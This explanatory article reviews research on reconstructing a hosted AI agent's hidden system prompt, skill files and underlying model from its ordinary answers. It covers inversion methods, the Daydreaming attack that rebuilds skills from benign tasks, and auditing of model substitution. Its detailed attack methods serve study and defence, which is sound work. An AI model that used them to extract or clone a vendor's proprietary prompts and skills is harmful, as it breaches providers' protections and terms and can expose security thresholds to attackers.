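# Inferring an AI agent's hidden prompts, tools and model from ordinary answers

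## What does a hosted agent hide, and what can its users see?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by calling software tools and reading the results until it has an answer. Companies now sell agents as hosted services. The customer sends a task and receives finished work, while the company hides the instructions, tools, reference data and sometimes the model's identity. Every answer depends on these hidden parts, so a customer who collects enough answers may be able to infer them without asking for them.

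Inferring what an agent hides from its answers resembles a problem computer scientists have studied since the 1970s, which is how outsiders can combine statistics about groups to expose one person. Census agencies, for example, publish such statistics while keeping individual records private. Researchers have described attacks such as the tracker, a permitted query that lets a user calculate the answer to a forbidden one, and defences that refuse, distort or limit answers. Whether those defences suit agents depends first on what an agent hides and how much of its work a customer can see.

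### The parts of one agent

*Daydreaming* (Tsai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) works through the example of a hosted service that triages security alerts, a composite modelled on products already on sale. Its customers are companies that submit alerts from their own networks. An alert might show a machine contacting an outside server at suspiciously regular intervals ("beaconing"), or one address trying many ports in turn. The service returns a verdict with the evidence for it. The vendor publishes nothing about its method beyond a name and one line of description.

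Tsai and colleagues write the agent behind that line as $(M, \Pi, \mathcal{T}, S)$. $M$ is the language model. $\Pi$ is the orchestration, the software that runs the model and routes work to tools. It includes the system prompt, the provider's hidden instructions placed before each user's request. $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of tools, functions the agent can call, each with a schema listing its name and arguments. In the triage service, one tool looks for beaconing and another measures how widely traffic spreads across ports. $S$ is the skill, a package the agent loads for this specialised job. It contains an instruction document and supporting files: escalation rules, lists of known threats, threshold tables, report templates and helper scripts.

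This notation has no separate letter for data stores. The triage vendor's threat lists are among the skill's files, while other agents reach a database or document collection through a tool. "Backend" usually means everything that runs behind the interface: the model, the data stores and the serving software.

How these parts work together is easiest to follow as a growing transcript, which is how Evertz, Chlosta and colleagues (2024), in *Whispers in the Machine*, describe it. The transcript opens with the system prompt and the user's request. The model then adds items one at a time. Some are ordinary text. Others are tool calls, structured strings that name a tool and supply its arguments. The orchestration layer intercepts each call, runs the function and puts the result back into the transcript, where the model reads it as further input. The loop ends when the model writes its final response.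 After $n$ steps the transcript is

$$\tau_n = (x^{sys}, x^{usr}, a_1, a_2, \dots, a_n).$$

The customer wrote $x^{usr}$ and reads $a_n$. Everything else is the provider's to show or withhold.

A hosted agent's hidden system prompt can run to thousands of words. In *Configuration, Not Conscience*, Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026) collected 407 system prompts from 62 vendors, most of them leaked or reconstructed by outsiders. The prompts for chat assistants averaged 5,630 words and those for coding agents 3,878. A simple classifier assigned about 58% of the words to tools and working procedures and about 5% to safety policy. These shares are rough because the classifier was right on only 35 of 48 trial passages, and nobody can confirm that every leaked file is genuine.

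There is some evidence that leaked system prompts are authentic. Anthropic publishes system prompts for its Claude models, and Patsakis and colleagues compared five of them with leaked versions. In four of the five pairs, 76% to 94% of the five-word sequences in the published prompt also appeared in the leaked one. But the published prompts averaged 3,080 words and the leaked ones 20,215, and most of the difference concerned tools. Even a provider that publishes its system prompts seems to withhold most of the text it gives the model.

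### Three levels of visibility

Products differ in how much of the transcript they show the customer. Tsai and colleagues distinguish three levels of visibility, each including everything visible at the one before.

| Level | What the customer has | What one alert yields | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | The final message and any returned files | A report escalating three traffic flows, two for beaconing and one for a port scan | Automated medical coding; customer support billed per resolved case |
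| Trace | Also the tool calls, their arguments and their results | Also the time window given to the beaconing tool (300) and a measured port entropy of 6.4 | Agents and monitoring systems that display tool activity |
| Differential | Also the model, the orchestration and the tools, and a run of the same task without the skill | Also the unskilled agent's report, a traffic summary that escalates nothing | A downloadable model with published orchestration software, and the skill served separately from protected hardware |

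A trace is the record of an agent's intermediate tool calls and their results. Providers show it so that customers can check work they did not do themselves. It reveals more than the verdict does, but less than it may seem to. The entropy of 6.4 is a property of this alert and does not reveal the vendor's threshold. The agent chose the window of 300, but a reader of the trace cannot tell whether that setting came from the skill, the system prompt or the model's default behavior.

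The differential level removes that doubt about origins. The model, the orchestration and the tools are held fixed, so any systematic difference between the two runs must come from the skill. This relies on the strong assumption that the outsider already has the rest of the agent, including the system prompt, and that only the skill is still secret. Most customers of a hosted service are at one of the other two levels.

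### Disclosure, inference and kinds of recovery

Much of the research on leaks from language models is about direct disclosure, where an attacker gets the agent to state its hidden material. Evertz and colleagues place a secret string $s$ in the agent's environment and count a leak whenever $s$ appears verbatim in a message the attacker can observe. They chose this narrow test because models paraphrase and summarise, people disagree about what is sensitive, and a system that cannot protect one fixed string is unlikely to protect anything subtler.

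An answer can pass the string test and still depend on hidden text. A triage report that copies nothing from the vendor's threshold table would pass, even though the table determined which alerts the report escalated. Tsai and colleagues call the route through copied text the disclosure path and the route through ordinary answers the work path. A provider can block requests for its instructions and filter out replies that copy them, but neither defense affects the work path, because the customer sends benign queries, meaning tasks that an ordinary customer could submit and that ask for nothing hidden.

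Answers that are harmless individually may reveal a protected fact when combined. A provider that checks each answer separately can therefore approve them all and still reveal the fact.

That is the inference problem, which *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* (Denning and Schlorer, 1983) illustrates with salaries. An electrical engineering department has one female professor, and the university releases the total salary of all its professors and the total for the men. Subtracting the second total from the first gives her salary, though neither total mentions her. The paper calls this exact disclosure and distinguishes it from approximate disclosure, where an outsider only narrows the range of possible values. Disclosure from agents is mostly approximate. Each verdict from the triage service shows which side of a cutoff an alert falls on, and verdicts on further alerts narrow the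 range in which the cutoff can lie. This is less exact than subtraction because an agent may answer the same request differently on different days.

An outsider can succeed by three standards, and a result that meets one can fail another. Exact recovery reproduces the hidden text word for word. Semantic recovery reproduces its meaning in other words, so the outsider could state the vendor's escalation rule correctly without knowing its wording. Functional recovery builds a substitute that behaves like the original, whatever its text, such as a triage skill that escalates exactly the alerts the vendor's would.

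Exact recovery runs into a limit that no amount of patience removes. Tsai and colleagues prove it with two skills, $S_0$ and $S_1$, that differ only in material the software never uses, such as a stray comment. Every possible series of tasks then produces the same distribution of results under both. The outsider's final guess must also have one common distribution, $\mu$. If the two skills were equally likely at the start, the chance of naming the right one is

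$$\tfrac{1}{2}\mu(S_0) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mu(S_1) \le \tfrac{1}{2},$$

which is no better than a coin toss. Traces do not help, because the comment leaves no mark on them either. The theorem should not comfort a vendor much. It protects precisely the material that has no effect on the work, and a competitor has no use for that.

It is hard to measure how much of a hidden prompt's meaning a reconstruction has recovered. Researchers commonly use a language model to turn each text into a list of numbers, then measure how closely the lists align, with 1 as the maximum. When Patsakis and colleagues compared prompts from different companies this way, those of two coding agents, Devin and Amp, scored 0.915 for similarity of meaning but 0.014 for shared wording. Across all the pairs they compared, the two measures were only weakly correlated (0.175). So a reconstructed prompt may score well on meaning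 because it describes the right type of product. A high score is hard to interpret without knowing what a competent guess from the public description would have scored.

For functional recovery the test is performance on new work. Tsai and colleagues define the value of a skill $P$ as

$$U(P) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{eval}}}\left[v_x(y_P(x))\right].$$

Here $x$ is a task not used in the reconstruction, $y_P(x)$ is what an agent equipped with $P$ returns for it, and $v_x$ is a program that grades the result between 0 and 1. By this measure, their best reconstruction, built from final outputs alone, made up 86.8% of the difference in score between an agent with no skill and one with the original. Of the three standards, this one is closest to a vendor's commercial worry, since customers pay for verdicts and never see the files.

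### Why providers hide these parts, and why customers look

The triage example makes the commercial motive clear. Experts and engineers may spend years finding out which alerts are worth waking an analyst for, and the result fits into a folder that anyone could copy and install on another agent. Harvey already sells this sort of hosted expertise in law, Dropzone in security operations, and Nym in medical coding. Tsai and colleagues note that vendors' terms of service forbid customers to reverse-engineer the service or use its outputs to build a competing one.

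Security is the other motive. An intruder who knew the triage service's thresholds could try to stay below them. *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, an entry in the Open Worldwide Application Security Project's (OWASP) widely used list of risks, gives the example of a bank's chatbot whose prompt includes the daily transaction limit. An attacker who reads the prompt learns what limit to bypass. The entry also warns that naming the type of database behind a tool helps someone choose an attack on it. *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM*, a guide from the training company SecureFlag, points out that tool schemas give attackers specific tool names and parameters to target, even when no password leaks. In a sample covering all 62 vendors, Patsakis and colleagues found at least one protective technique in the prompts of 35, and most of those relied only on a non-disclosure instruction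 to the model.

Customers also have legitimate reasons to investigate a hosted agent, most commonly to find out which model they are paying for. A provider that bills for an expensive model can answer some requests with a cheaper one. *API-TAIL* (2026), a study of how to detect this, notes that partial substitution can't be seen in any single response, so an auditor has to pool many. Auditors therefore rely on information accumulated over many ordinary answers, as do people trying to steal an agent's skills. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), which examines services that pass requests on to several companies' models, lists misconfiguration and cost control as causes of a mismatch, alongside misrepresentation.

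In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that claim to pass requests on to well-known models. They found 17 in use across 187 academic papers. Three resellers, chosen partly for their popularity, offered 24 model endpoints that the team could test by fingerprinting, which means identifying a model from its behaviour. Eleven failed. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash answered 83.82% correctly through the official channel and about 37% through the resellers. A researcher who used one of these endpoints may therefore have published results about a different model from the one they named. Zhang and colleagues stress that a failed fingerprint is evidence about the backend, not proof. Results from three grey-market resellers are also weak evidence about established providers.

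Secrecy about one part of an agent can also make another part harder to check. *AgentProv* (2026), a study of how to verify the model behind an agent, found that tests based on wording can make an honest provider look as if it has substituted another model, because the provider's system prompt changes how the model writes. Tsai and colleagues list auditing and interoperability among the legitimate uses of reconstruction. For example, a company about to give an agent access to its customer records has good reason to ask whether a real access check protects those records or only a sentence in the prompt.

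In its 2025 entry on system prompts, OWASP says that the system prompt "should not be considered a secret" or used as a security control. It advises developers to keep passwords, keys and connection strings out of the prompt and to enforce permissions in separate, predictable software. OWASP also says, without offering measurements, that attackers who use the application "will almost certainly be able to determine many of the guardrails" even without the prompt's exact wording.

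OWASP (2026) issued its current list in August. According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, the new edition renames the category "hidden context exposure" and extends it to any hidden material that an attacker can read. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, an article produced in partnership with OWASP, lists system prompts, developer instructions, tool schemas and policy information as examples. Developers should assume that outsiders can discover all of this material, keep credentials and tokens out of it, and never rely on it alone to control permissions.

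This advice is sound for credentials, and a provider can follow it completely, because the agent's answers do not depend on the model reading a password. The triage vendor can also move its thresholds out of the prompt and into a program on a locked server, but every verdict will still depend on them.

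## How much of a hidden prompt can be recovered from ordinary answers?

Prompt inversion means working backwards from a language model's answers to the prompt behind them. Most researchers treat it as a learning problem. They collect many prompts whose text they know, run each one through a language model and save the outputs. A second model, the inverter, then trains on these pairs by reading the outputs and trying to write the prompt. If $x$ is the prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ are outputs it produced, the inverter learns the distribution

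$$p(x \mid y_1, \dots, y_n; \theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the inverter's adjustable parameters. After training, it can take outputs from a prompt it has never seen and write a likely candidate.

In *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024) give an example in which the hidden prompt is a multiple-choice question about which energy source is nonrenewable. One answer names coal and explains why, another mentions "the options given", and a third puts a letter in front of "coal". All three reveal the topic, and the last two also show that the question listed options. An inverter, which is a model that reconstructs prompts from answers, learns to use both kinds of clue when it is trained on thousands of prompts paired with their answers. It also learns what prompts in its training set usually look like, so it may do much worse on other kinds of prompts.

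### From probabilities to plain text

The first methods for recovering hidden prompts had access to a language model's probabilities as well as its text. The model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and before each one it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) showed in *Language Model Inversion* that these probabilities hold traces of words much earlier in the text. They took 100 Wikipedia passages, replaced one word in the first sentence of each with a synonym, and found that the probabilities still differed far past that word. Much of the difference was among improbable tokens, which the model almost never writes, so a person reading the output would miss it.

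Morris and colleagues trained an inverter on the probabilities for a single next token, using a collection of 2.33 million prompts. It recovered 27% of test prompts word for word for Llama-2, an openly downloadable model from Meta, and 23% for the chat version, which has further training to follow instructions. An inverter trained on the chat version's text instead of its probabilities recovered none word for word.

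Zhang and colleagues made up for the loss of the probabilities by using more text. Their method, output2prompt, reads 64 outputs for each hidden prompt, and all of them come from normal queries. Reading so many together is expensive, because a standard encoder compares every token with every other. With $n$ outputs of length $l$, its memory use grows as $n^2l^2$. Zhang and colleagues reasoned that separate outputs have little to tell the encoder about one another, so they encoded each alone and joined the results:

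$$h = \mathrm{Enc}(y_1) \oplus \mathrm{Enc}(y_2) \oplus \dots \oplus \mathrm{Enc}(y_n).$$

Memory use then grows as $nl^2$, which cuts it 64-fold for 64 outputs, and accuracy falls only slightly. The inverter needed just 30,000 training prompts.

On Llama-2 Chat, output2prompt recovered 21.1% of prompts exactly and scored 96.7 out of 100 for similarity of meaning. The older method, which had access to the probabilities, recovered 26.6% exactly and scored 93.5 for similarity. Gains levelled off after 64 outputs. The trained inverter also recovered the meaning of prompts from the outputs of three models it had never seen, GPT-3.5, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2B, with similarity above 92 each time, but exact recovery fell to between 6% and 9%.

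All these figures are for user prompts of at most 64 tokens, mostly single questions or instructions. They are the best-known results for output2prompt, but they do not measure how well it recovers a provider's system prompt.

### What the scores measure

Exact match is the share of reconstructions identical to the original. It is the easiest score to interpret and the harshest, since a reconstruction that changes one harmless word counts as a failure. The other common scores give partial credit. BLEU measures how many of the reconstruction's short word sequences also occur in the original, and it is sensitive to length. Token F1 ignores word order. If $P$ is the share of the reconstruction's tokens that appear in the original, and $R$ is the share of the original's tokens that appear in the reconstruction, then

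$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

A recovered prompt can have high word overlap with the original and still get an important detail wrong. Suppose the triage service's prompt contained the rule "escalate alerts when port entropy exceeds 6", and an inverter returned the same rule with 3 instead of 6. Six of the seven words match, so token F1 is about 86%, but a service using the recovered rule would escalate a different set of alerts.

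The 96.7 for similarity of meaning is a cosine similarity, calculated from the lists of numbers, $a$ and $b$, that an embedding model produces for the two prompts:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}.$$

Researchers often report embedding similarity multiplied by 100, so it can be mistaken for the percentage of the prompt recovered. In the experiments by Morris and colleagues, GPT-4 guessed prompts after seeing a few examples. Its guesses scored 79.3 for embedding similarity, although none matched the original exactly and token F1 was only 25.4. Poor guesses can therefore score close to 80. The score also depends on the embedding model. Li and Klabjan (2024), in *Reverse Prompt Engineering*, scored one set of reconstructions with two of OpenAI's embedding models and got 90.1 from the older and 71.2 from the newer. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in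 *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, dropped the measure because earlier scores were so high that it seemed saturated.

A test of prompt length by Zhang and colleagues gives the clearest evidence of what cosine similarity misses. When the hidden prompts averaged 192 tokens, the reconstructions averaged 182 and scored 97.8 on cosine similarity. When the hidden prompts averaged 433 tokens, the reconstructions averaged only 204, less than half as long, but still scored 97.4. BLEU fell from 36.7 to 14.0. Zhang and colleagues describe the longer prompts as rephrased more concisely, which is fair if the aim is to capture a chatbot's general purpose. But a shorter paraphrase may also drop an exception or a numerical limit, and cosine similarity would barely change.

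Zhang and colleagues also asked GPT-4o whether each pair of prompts would be likely to produce similar outputs. This is closer to measuring functional recovery, but GPT-4o predicted the outputs without running the prompts. Its judgments sometimes moved in the opposite direction to cosine similarity. After extra training on one set of prompts, cosine similarity rose from 83.9 to 92.0, while the share of pairs GPT-4o judged similar fell from 77.2% to 54.5%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to noise in GPT-4o's judgments. A firmer test would run both prompts and compare their behaviour on the task. *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?* (2026) sets this standard for functional equivalence.

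### System prompts are harder

Zhang and colleagues found no large public collection of system prompts, so they made one. They took the names and descriptions of 26,000 GPTs, the customised versions of ChatGPT that OpenAI lists in its GPT Store, and had GPT-3.5 write a system prompt of about 200 tokens for each. They trained an inverter on these synthetic prompts and tested it on three sets: more synthetic prompts, short prompts that tell a chatbot to play a role, and 29 real prompts from the GPT Store. The table shows its scores without extra training for any test set, alongside those of the separate inverter for user prompts.

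| Hidden prompts | Cosine similarity | BLEU | Token F1 | GPT-4o judged similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User prompts like those in training | 96.7 | 56.9 | 79.5 | 82.9% |
| User prompts from ShareGPT, a site for sharing chats | 84.2 | 2.5 | 29.5 | 43.8% |
| Synthetic system prompts | 98.1 | 36.8 | 73.8 | 99.0% |
| Role-playing system prompts | 83.9 | 2.1 | 28.8 | 77.2% |
| Real GPT Store prompts | 89.9 | 6.4 | 37.6 | 65.5% |

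Scores drop sharply from synthetic to real prompts on every measure except cosine similarity. Training further on fifty real prompts did not help, and cosine similarity fell slightly to 88.8. One reason for the drop may be that GPT-3.5 wrote every synthetic prompt to the same specification, so the inverter could learn their shared style along with their content. GPT-3.5 also wrote them from public descriptions, and the paper has no baseline that guesses the prompt from the description alone.

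The queries were also unusually helpful to the inverter because they invited the app to describe itself and its uses, though they were harmless and gave it no reason to refuse. The triage service's verdicts depend on its prompt but don't summarise it, so these experiments are weaker evidence about inference from finished work than the phrase "normal user queries" suggests.

Later studies confirm that system prompts are hard to recover exactly, even with better access. In *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025) used the target model as part of the inverter, which requires a copy of its weights. On 500 of the synthetic system prompts, their method scored 92.8 for similarity, and GPT-4o approved 94.2% of the reconstructions, but only two (0.4%) were exact. Output2prompt, which they retrained for the comparison, scored 91.4 for similarity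 and recovered none exactly.

Nazir and colleagues returned to token probabilities, using them from many steps of the output because some parts of a prompt may not affect the answer until later. This was practical because a model with vocabulary size $V$ computes its raw scores as $\ell = Wh$, where the internal state $h$ has only $D$ entries and $D$ is much smaller than $V$. About $D$ probabilities therefore contain the information in all $V$. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, that is roughly 4,600 values per step, compared with 100,277 for the earlier method.

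This method recovered 51% of user prompts to Llama-2 Chat exactly, more than twice the best earlier result from probabilities. Its token F1 was 88.9 on those prompts but only 34.1 on system prompts from the GPT Store. Further training on fifty examples raised the system-prompt score to 43.7. Nazir and colleagues suspect that chat models' training makes them less likely to repeat their system messages. Ye and colleagues point instead to the length and complexity of system prompts, which may set a role, a tone and limits on what the assistant should discuss. Both explanations could be right, and neither study separates them. A provider can block the probability-based attack by removing the interface feature it depends on, which would leave the outsider with only the text of the answers.

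### Five answers, then one

Li and Klabjan's method, Reverse Prompt Engineering, needs five answers and no training. A general-purpose language model proposes several prompts that might have produced the answers. The method runs each candidate, compares the new output with the original answers, and has the model revise the candidates based on the differences. It repeats this for several rounds, keeping the best. Recovering each prompt takes 230 queries and about 130,000 tokens, whereas output2prompt needed 1.92 million outputs to build its training set but very little work per prompt after that.

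On 100 role-playing system prompts, Reverse Prompt Engineering beat output2prompt's system-prompt version by 2.3% under one embedding model and 8.1% under the other, while using fewer outputs than the 64 given to output2prompt. Its results also always read as normal language, which output2prompt's sometimes did not. However, the test set favored Reverse Prompt Engineering, because output2prompt had been trained on prompts in a different style.

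Its hardest cases were prompts that restrict what the model may write. One told the model to act as an artist who draws any requested object in text characters, with no explanation. All five answers were the same drawing of a cat. The reconstructed prompt was a request for a drawing of a cat, which explains the answers but misses the standing instruction to draw whatever the user names. Hosted agents pose the same difficulty because each answer reflects both the customer's request and the provider's instructions, and repeated answers to one request cannot show which parts came from the request and which from the instructions.

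Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026), in *PTP*, reduced the requirement to a single answer. Their title promises "near-exact prompt reconstruction". An ordinary language model learns to predict the next token from the ones before it, $P(y_t \mid y_{<t})$. PTP, which stands for previous-token prediction, trains a model in the opposite direction:

$$P(y_{t-1} \mid y_{\ge t}).$$

The inverter trains on reversed text from the target model, so it learns to work from the end of an answer towards its beginning. After a little extra training on real pairs of prompts and answers, it can continue past the beginning of the answer into the prompt.

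Suhail and colleagues tested PTP on 100 user prompts of about 25 to 30 tokens each, with Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model, as the target. They report an "exact match" score of 64.77, compared with 25.44 for the best version of output2prompt. The score probably counts matching tokens. It can't be the percentage of prompts recovered in full, because each of those would have a token F1 of 100 and the average F1 would be at least 64.77, but they report 63.64. The score therefore isn't comparable with the 21.1% in output2prompt's own paper, and "near-exact" is best read as a claim about individual tokens.

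Even so, PTP did better than output2prompt on token-level scores in a direct comparison, though slightly worse on cosine similarity (86.1 against 89.4). Suhail and colleagues also ran the reconstructed prompts and compared the new answers with the original ones, a check that much of the earlier work lacks. Similarity between answers was 88.1 for PTP and 86.2 for output2prompt, a difference within the margin of error. PTP's exact-match score dropped to 17 when the answers came from Llama-2 but the inverter had learned from Qwen. This drop matters for hosted services, where an outsider may not know which model wrote the answer. All the tests used short user prompts, so they don't show whether one answer is enough to recover a system prompt.

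### Copying deployed apps

The prompt's wording does not matter for functional recovery. Researchers use the term "prompt stealing" for inferring a prompt from inputs and outputs, and *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) notes that it mainly enables functional imitation. The main evidence on deployed products comes from *PRSA* (2024), in which Yang, Li and colleagues built substitutes for prompts on sale in online marketplaces and for apps in the GPT Store.

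Yang and colleagues' method starts with as little as one input and its output. A language model guesses the prompt, guided by what the researchers have learned from public prompts in the same category, such as advertising copy or travel advice. A second stage removes words specific to the original input so that the guessed prompt will work on other inputs. The researchers judge the guessed prompt by how closely its outputs match those of the real prompt in meaning, grammar and structure.

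The GPT Store apps were instructed not to reveal their prompts. With one query, PRSA succeeded in up to 48% of attempts, while attacks that tried to make the app disclose its prompt succeeded in 8%. The gap makes sense because PRSA needs only an ordinary answer. It is less certain how much the substitute prompts would be worth to a competitor. Similar output on an advertising task may be good enough to sell. In the triage service, however, two reports could have the same structure and nearly the same wording but differ on whether to wake an analyst.

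### The prompts of current agents

None of these studies reports recovering a system prompt as long as those used by current agents. *Arbiter* (2026) measured the prompts of three coding agents, taken from publicly available software, and found about 78,000 characters for Anthropic's Claude Code, 27,000 for Google's Gemini CLI and 22,000 for OpenAI's Codex CLI. At roughly four characters to a token, these prompts are 13 to 45 times as long as the longest group of prompts in output2prompt's length test. Output2prompt's inverter for system prompts is also limited to 256 tokens, so it could not return such a prompt in full even if the answers contained all of it.

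Word-for-word recovery looks unlikely at this scale. Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) concluded in *GPT, But Backwards* that no existing method reliably recovers a model's input from its output text or raw scores alone. Their own search used the model's weights as well as its scores and recovered natural text of up to 17 tokens.

Agent prompts are hard to recover partly because they are long, but also because many of their rules about tools and working procedures apply only in particular situations, such as when a tool fails or a file already exists. By Patsakis and colleagues' rough classification, tools and working procedures account for more than 80% of the words in prompts for coding and autonomous agents. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limit with an imagined prompt that tells a chatbot to act as a historian until the user types a certain keyword, and then as a futurist. Without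 the keyword, output2prompt would recover only the historian instructions. An agent's prompt may contain hundreds of such branches, and a customer's ordinary tasks may never reach most of them.

The hidden prompt can also change while an outsider is collecting answers. Gemini CLI assembles its prompt when it runs, from sections that the software switches on or off. Patsakis and colleagues found that new releases in the series they followed could replace thousands of words. Answers gathered over several months may therefore come from several different prompts.

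The published scores probably understate what an outsider could infer today. Output2prompt's inverter has 222 million parameters, PTP's has 600 million, and Reverse Prompt Engineering relied on GPT-3.5. A current model could probably recover more from the same answers, and an agent's long reports provide more text to work from than the short outputs in these experiments. An outsider would still have to guess at any rule that didn't affect those answers.

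## Can a specialised skill be rebuilt from the tasks an agent completes?

A skill should be easier than a system prompt to infer from finished work, because customers pay for exactly the work the skill guides. The triage skill, for example, applies its escalation rules to every alert, and the customer chooses which alerts to send. Tsai and colleagues designed an attack called Daydreaming to exploit this. It submits ordinary tasks and uses only the final message and any returned files, without ever asking the agent to reveal its skill or comment on a copy.

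### Testing rival hypotheses

Daydreaming starts with the skill's public name, its one-line description and the format of the tasks the service accepts. A language model controlled by the outsider proposes competing hypotheses about how the hidden skill behaves. It then designs a task for which those hypotheses predict different results, sends the task to the service, and discards the hypotheses whose predictions fail. It uses what it learns to guide the next round.

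Suppose the triage service lists its findings either by severity or by time. The two hypotheses predict opposite orders when a minor event comes before a serious one, so one report on such a case is enough to reject one of them. The method does not use a query on a pair of hypotheses that no task could tell apart. Engineers use the term system identification for this general approach of working out how a device behaves from its inputs and outputs.

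The outsider works from single behaviours to a plan for the whole skill, and then to complete files. During this process it runs its own agents, some with a candidate skill and one with none. The agent with no skill is an important control because a general-purpose model would do much of the work in the same way without special instructions. The outsider can learn little about the vendor's skill from behaviour that this agent also shows. Once the files are finished, the outsider can install them on another agent.

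Tsai and colleagues tested the attack on seven skills from SkillsBench, a public collection of agent tasks. One skill covers spreadsheets, one formal planning, two network traffic and attack detection, and three software vulnerabilities. They hosted the skills themselves and did not attack a commercial service. The hidden agent ran in turn on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot's Kimi K3. Google's smaller Gemini 3.7 Flash ran the attack, which made about 32 calls to the agent for each skill. Defences against direct disclosure stayed on throughout.

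The researchers then installed the rebuilt skills on a different model, GLM-5.3, and gave it five new tasks, some of which needed two or three skills together. The attack had no access to these tasks or their grading programs while rebuilding the skills.

Because the skills are public, Gemini might have been trained on them or might have guessed their contents from the descriptions. One comparison is evidence against both explanations. When Gemini wrote the skills from their public descriptions alone, GLM-5.3 passed 36.8% of the graders' checks, compared with 56.6% when it had no skill. A model better at guessing might have written more useful skills from the same descriptions.

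### The results behind 86.8%

The study reports two scores. Strict success is the share of runs in which the agent completed the whole task. The other score, $U$, gives partial credit: each task's grader makes several checks, and $U$ is the share that the agent passed. To show how much of the original skill's benefit a reconstruction $\hat S$ recovered, Tsai and colleagues calculate

$$\mathrm{NU} = \frac{U(\hat S) - U(\varnothing)}{U(S) - U(\varnothing)},$$

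where $S$ is the original skill and $\varnothing$ means no skill. A score of 0 means that the reconstruction was no better than having no skill, and 1 means that it matched the original. The score can also be negative or exceed 1. The same formula applied to strict success gives a second recovery rate.

Each cell in the table gives the percentage of checks passed, then the percentage of runs that completed the task. The three middle columns show results for skills rebuilt from services running on each model.

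| Task | No skill | Rebuilt from Opus 5 | Rebuilt from GPT-5.6 Sol | Rebuilt from Kimi K3 | Original skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein expression | 78.6 / 57.1 | 100 / 100 | 92.9 / 85.7 | 100 / 100 | 85.7 / 71.4 |
| Airport planning | 35.7 / 0 | 50.0 / 14.3 | 57.1 / 28.6 | 50.0 / 0 | 57.1 / 28.6 |
| Purchaser planning | 100 / 100 | 85.7 / 85.7 | 64.3 / 57.1 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Network intrusion | 15.3 / 0 | 71.4 / 0 | 39.8 / 0 | 60.2 / 0 | 100 / 100 |
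| Dependency audit | 53.6 / 0 | 75.0 / 0 | 78.6 / 14.3 | 92.9 / 71.4 | 78.6 / 14.3 |
| Average | 56.6 / 31.4 | 76.4 / 40.0 | 66.5 / 37.1 | 80.6 / 54.3 | 84.3 / 62.9 |
| Benefit recovered | 0 / 0 | 71.6 / 27.3 | 35.8 / 18.2 | 86.8 / 72.7 | 100 / 100 |

The 86.8% is the best of three results. The average is about 65%, and the average for strict success is about 39%.

Network intrusion is the task closest to the triage service, since one of its skills consists of thresholds for detecting port scans, beaconing and similar attacks. The original skills also helped most on this task, raising the pass rate on its checks from 15.3% to 100%, which is about 61% of their total benefit across the five tasks. The reconstructions recovered between 29% and 66% of that gain, but none ever completed the task. This may be somewhat reassuring to a security vendor, although a copy that passes most of the checks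 might still be good enough for a cheaper rival product.

Kimi K3's average is also raised by tasks on which its reconstruction beat the original. In the dependency audit, for example, the rebuilt skills completed 71.4% of runs and the originals 14.3%. The extra performance is useful to a competitor, but it can't have been copied from the vendor. If each task's score were capped at its score with the original skills, Kimi K3's recovery rate would fall from 86.8% to about 66% on checks, and from 72.7% to about 18% on strict success.

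Such a cap is severe because the original skills' scores are noisy. Every strict success rate in the table is a multiple of one seventh, which suggests seven runs per task. If so, the originals' advantage on protein expression was only one extra successful run. They had no advantage in purchaser planning, since GLM-5.3 completed every run without a skill, and two of the three reconstructions made it do worse.

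Evidence is mixed on whether it helps to choose each task based on earlier results. Tsai and colleagues compared Daydreaming with a simpler method that planned all its tasks in advance. Daydreaming's skills passed more checks with all three models, but the simpler method had a higher strict success rate with Opus 5 (53.3% against 40.0%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (60.0% against 37.1%).

### Similar behaviour, different contents

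The rebuilt files had little in common with the originals. Tsai and colleagues compared the Opus 5 reconstructions with the real skills item by item. The F1 score was .018 for exact constants, .050 for threshold rules, .200 each for file paths and executable scripts, and zero for both tool schemas and the conditions for using tools.

These scores mean that the reconstructions matched only one of the original skills' 104 constants exactly, or five within a 1% error, and one of 31 threshold rules. Yet the reconstructions recovered 71.6% of the benefit on checks. They probably specified what steps to take and what to include in the results, but left GLM-5.3 to choose most of the numbers. That would also fit their failure to complete the intrusion task, which depends on thresholds.

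Part of the mismatch is unavoidable, since no outsider can tell apart two skills that differ only in an unused comment. The full proof covers outsiders who adapt each task to everything they have seen so far. Let $h_{t-1}$ be the history before round $t$, $x_t$ the next task and $z_t$ what the outsider then observes. The probability of a complete series of $B$ tasks and observations under skill $S$ is

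$$\Pr\nolimits_S(x_1, z_1, \dots, x_B, z_B) = \prod_{t=1}^{B} q(x_t \mid h_{t-1})\, K^S(z_t \mid h_{t-1}, x_t).$$

The factor $q$ is the outsider's strategy. It depends only on the history and the outsider's own random choices, so it is the same whichever skill is installed. The factor $K^S$ is the service's behaviour. If the two skills behave alike after every possible history, their $K$ factors are equal, so the whole product is equal, and so is the distribution of any guess based on the history. Better questions change $q$ but cannot make the $K$ factors differ, and even unlimited queries only add more equal factors.

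The theorem applies to more than stray comments. A vendor might keep an escalation rule in the instruction document or in a script. If the agent acts identically either way, the outsider cannot tell which the vendor chose.

It does not explain most of the missing constants, though. A threshold that affects verdicts changes the agent's behaviour, so some task could reveal information about it. Failing to recover such a threshold was a practical failure, and a better attack or more queries might succeed.

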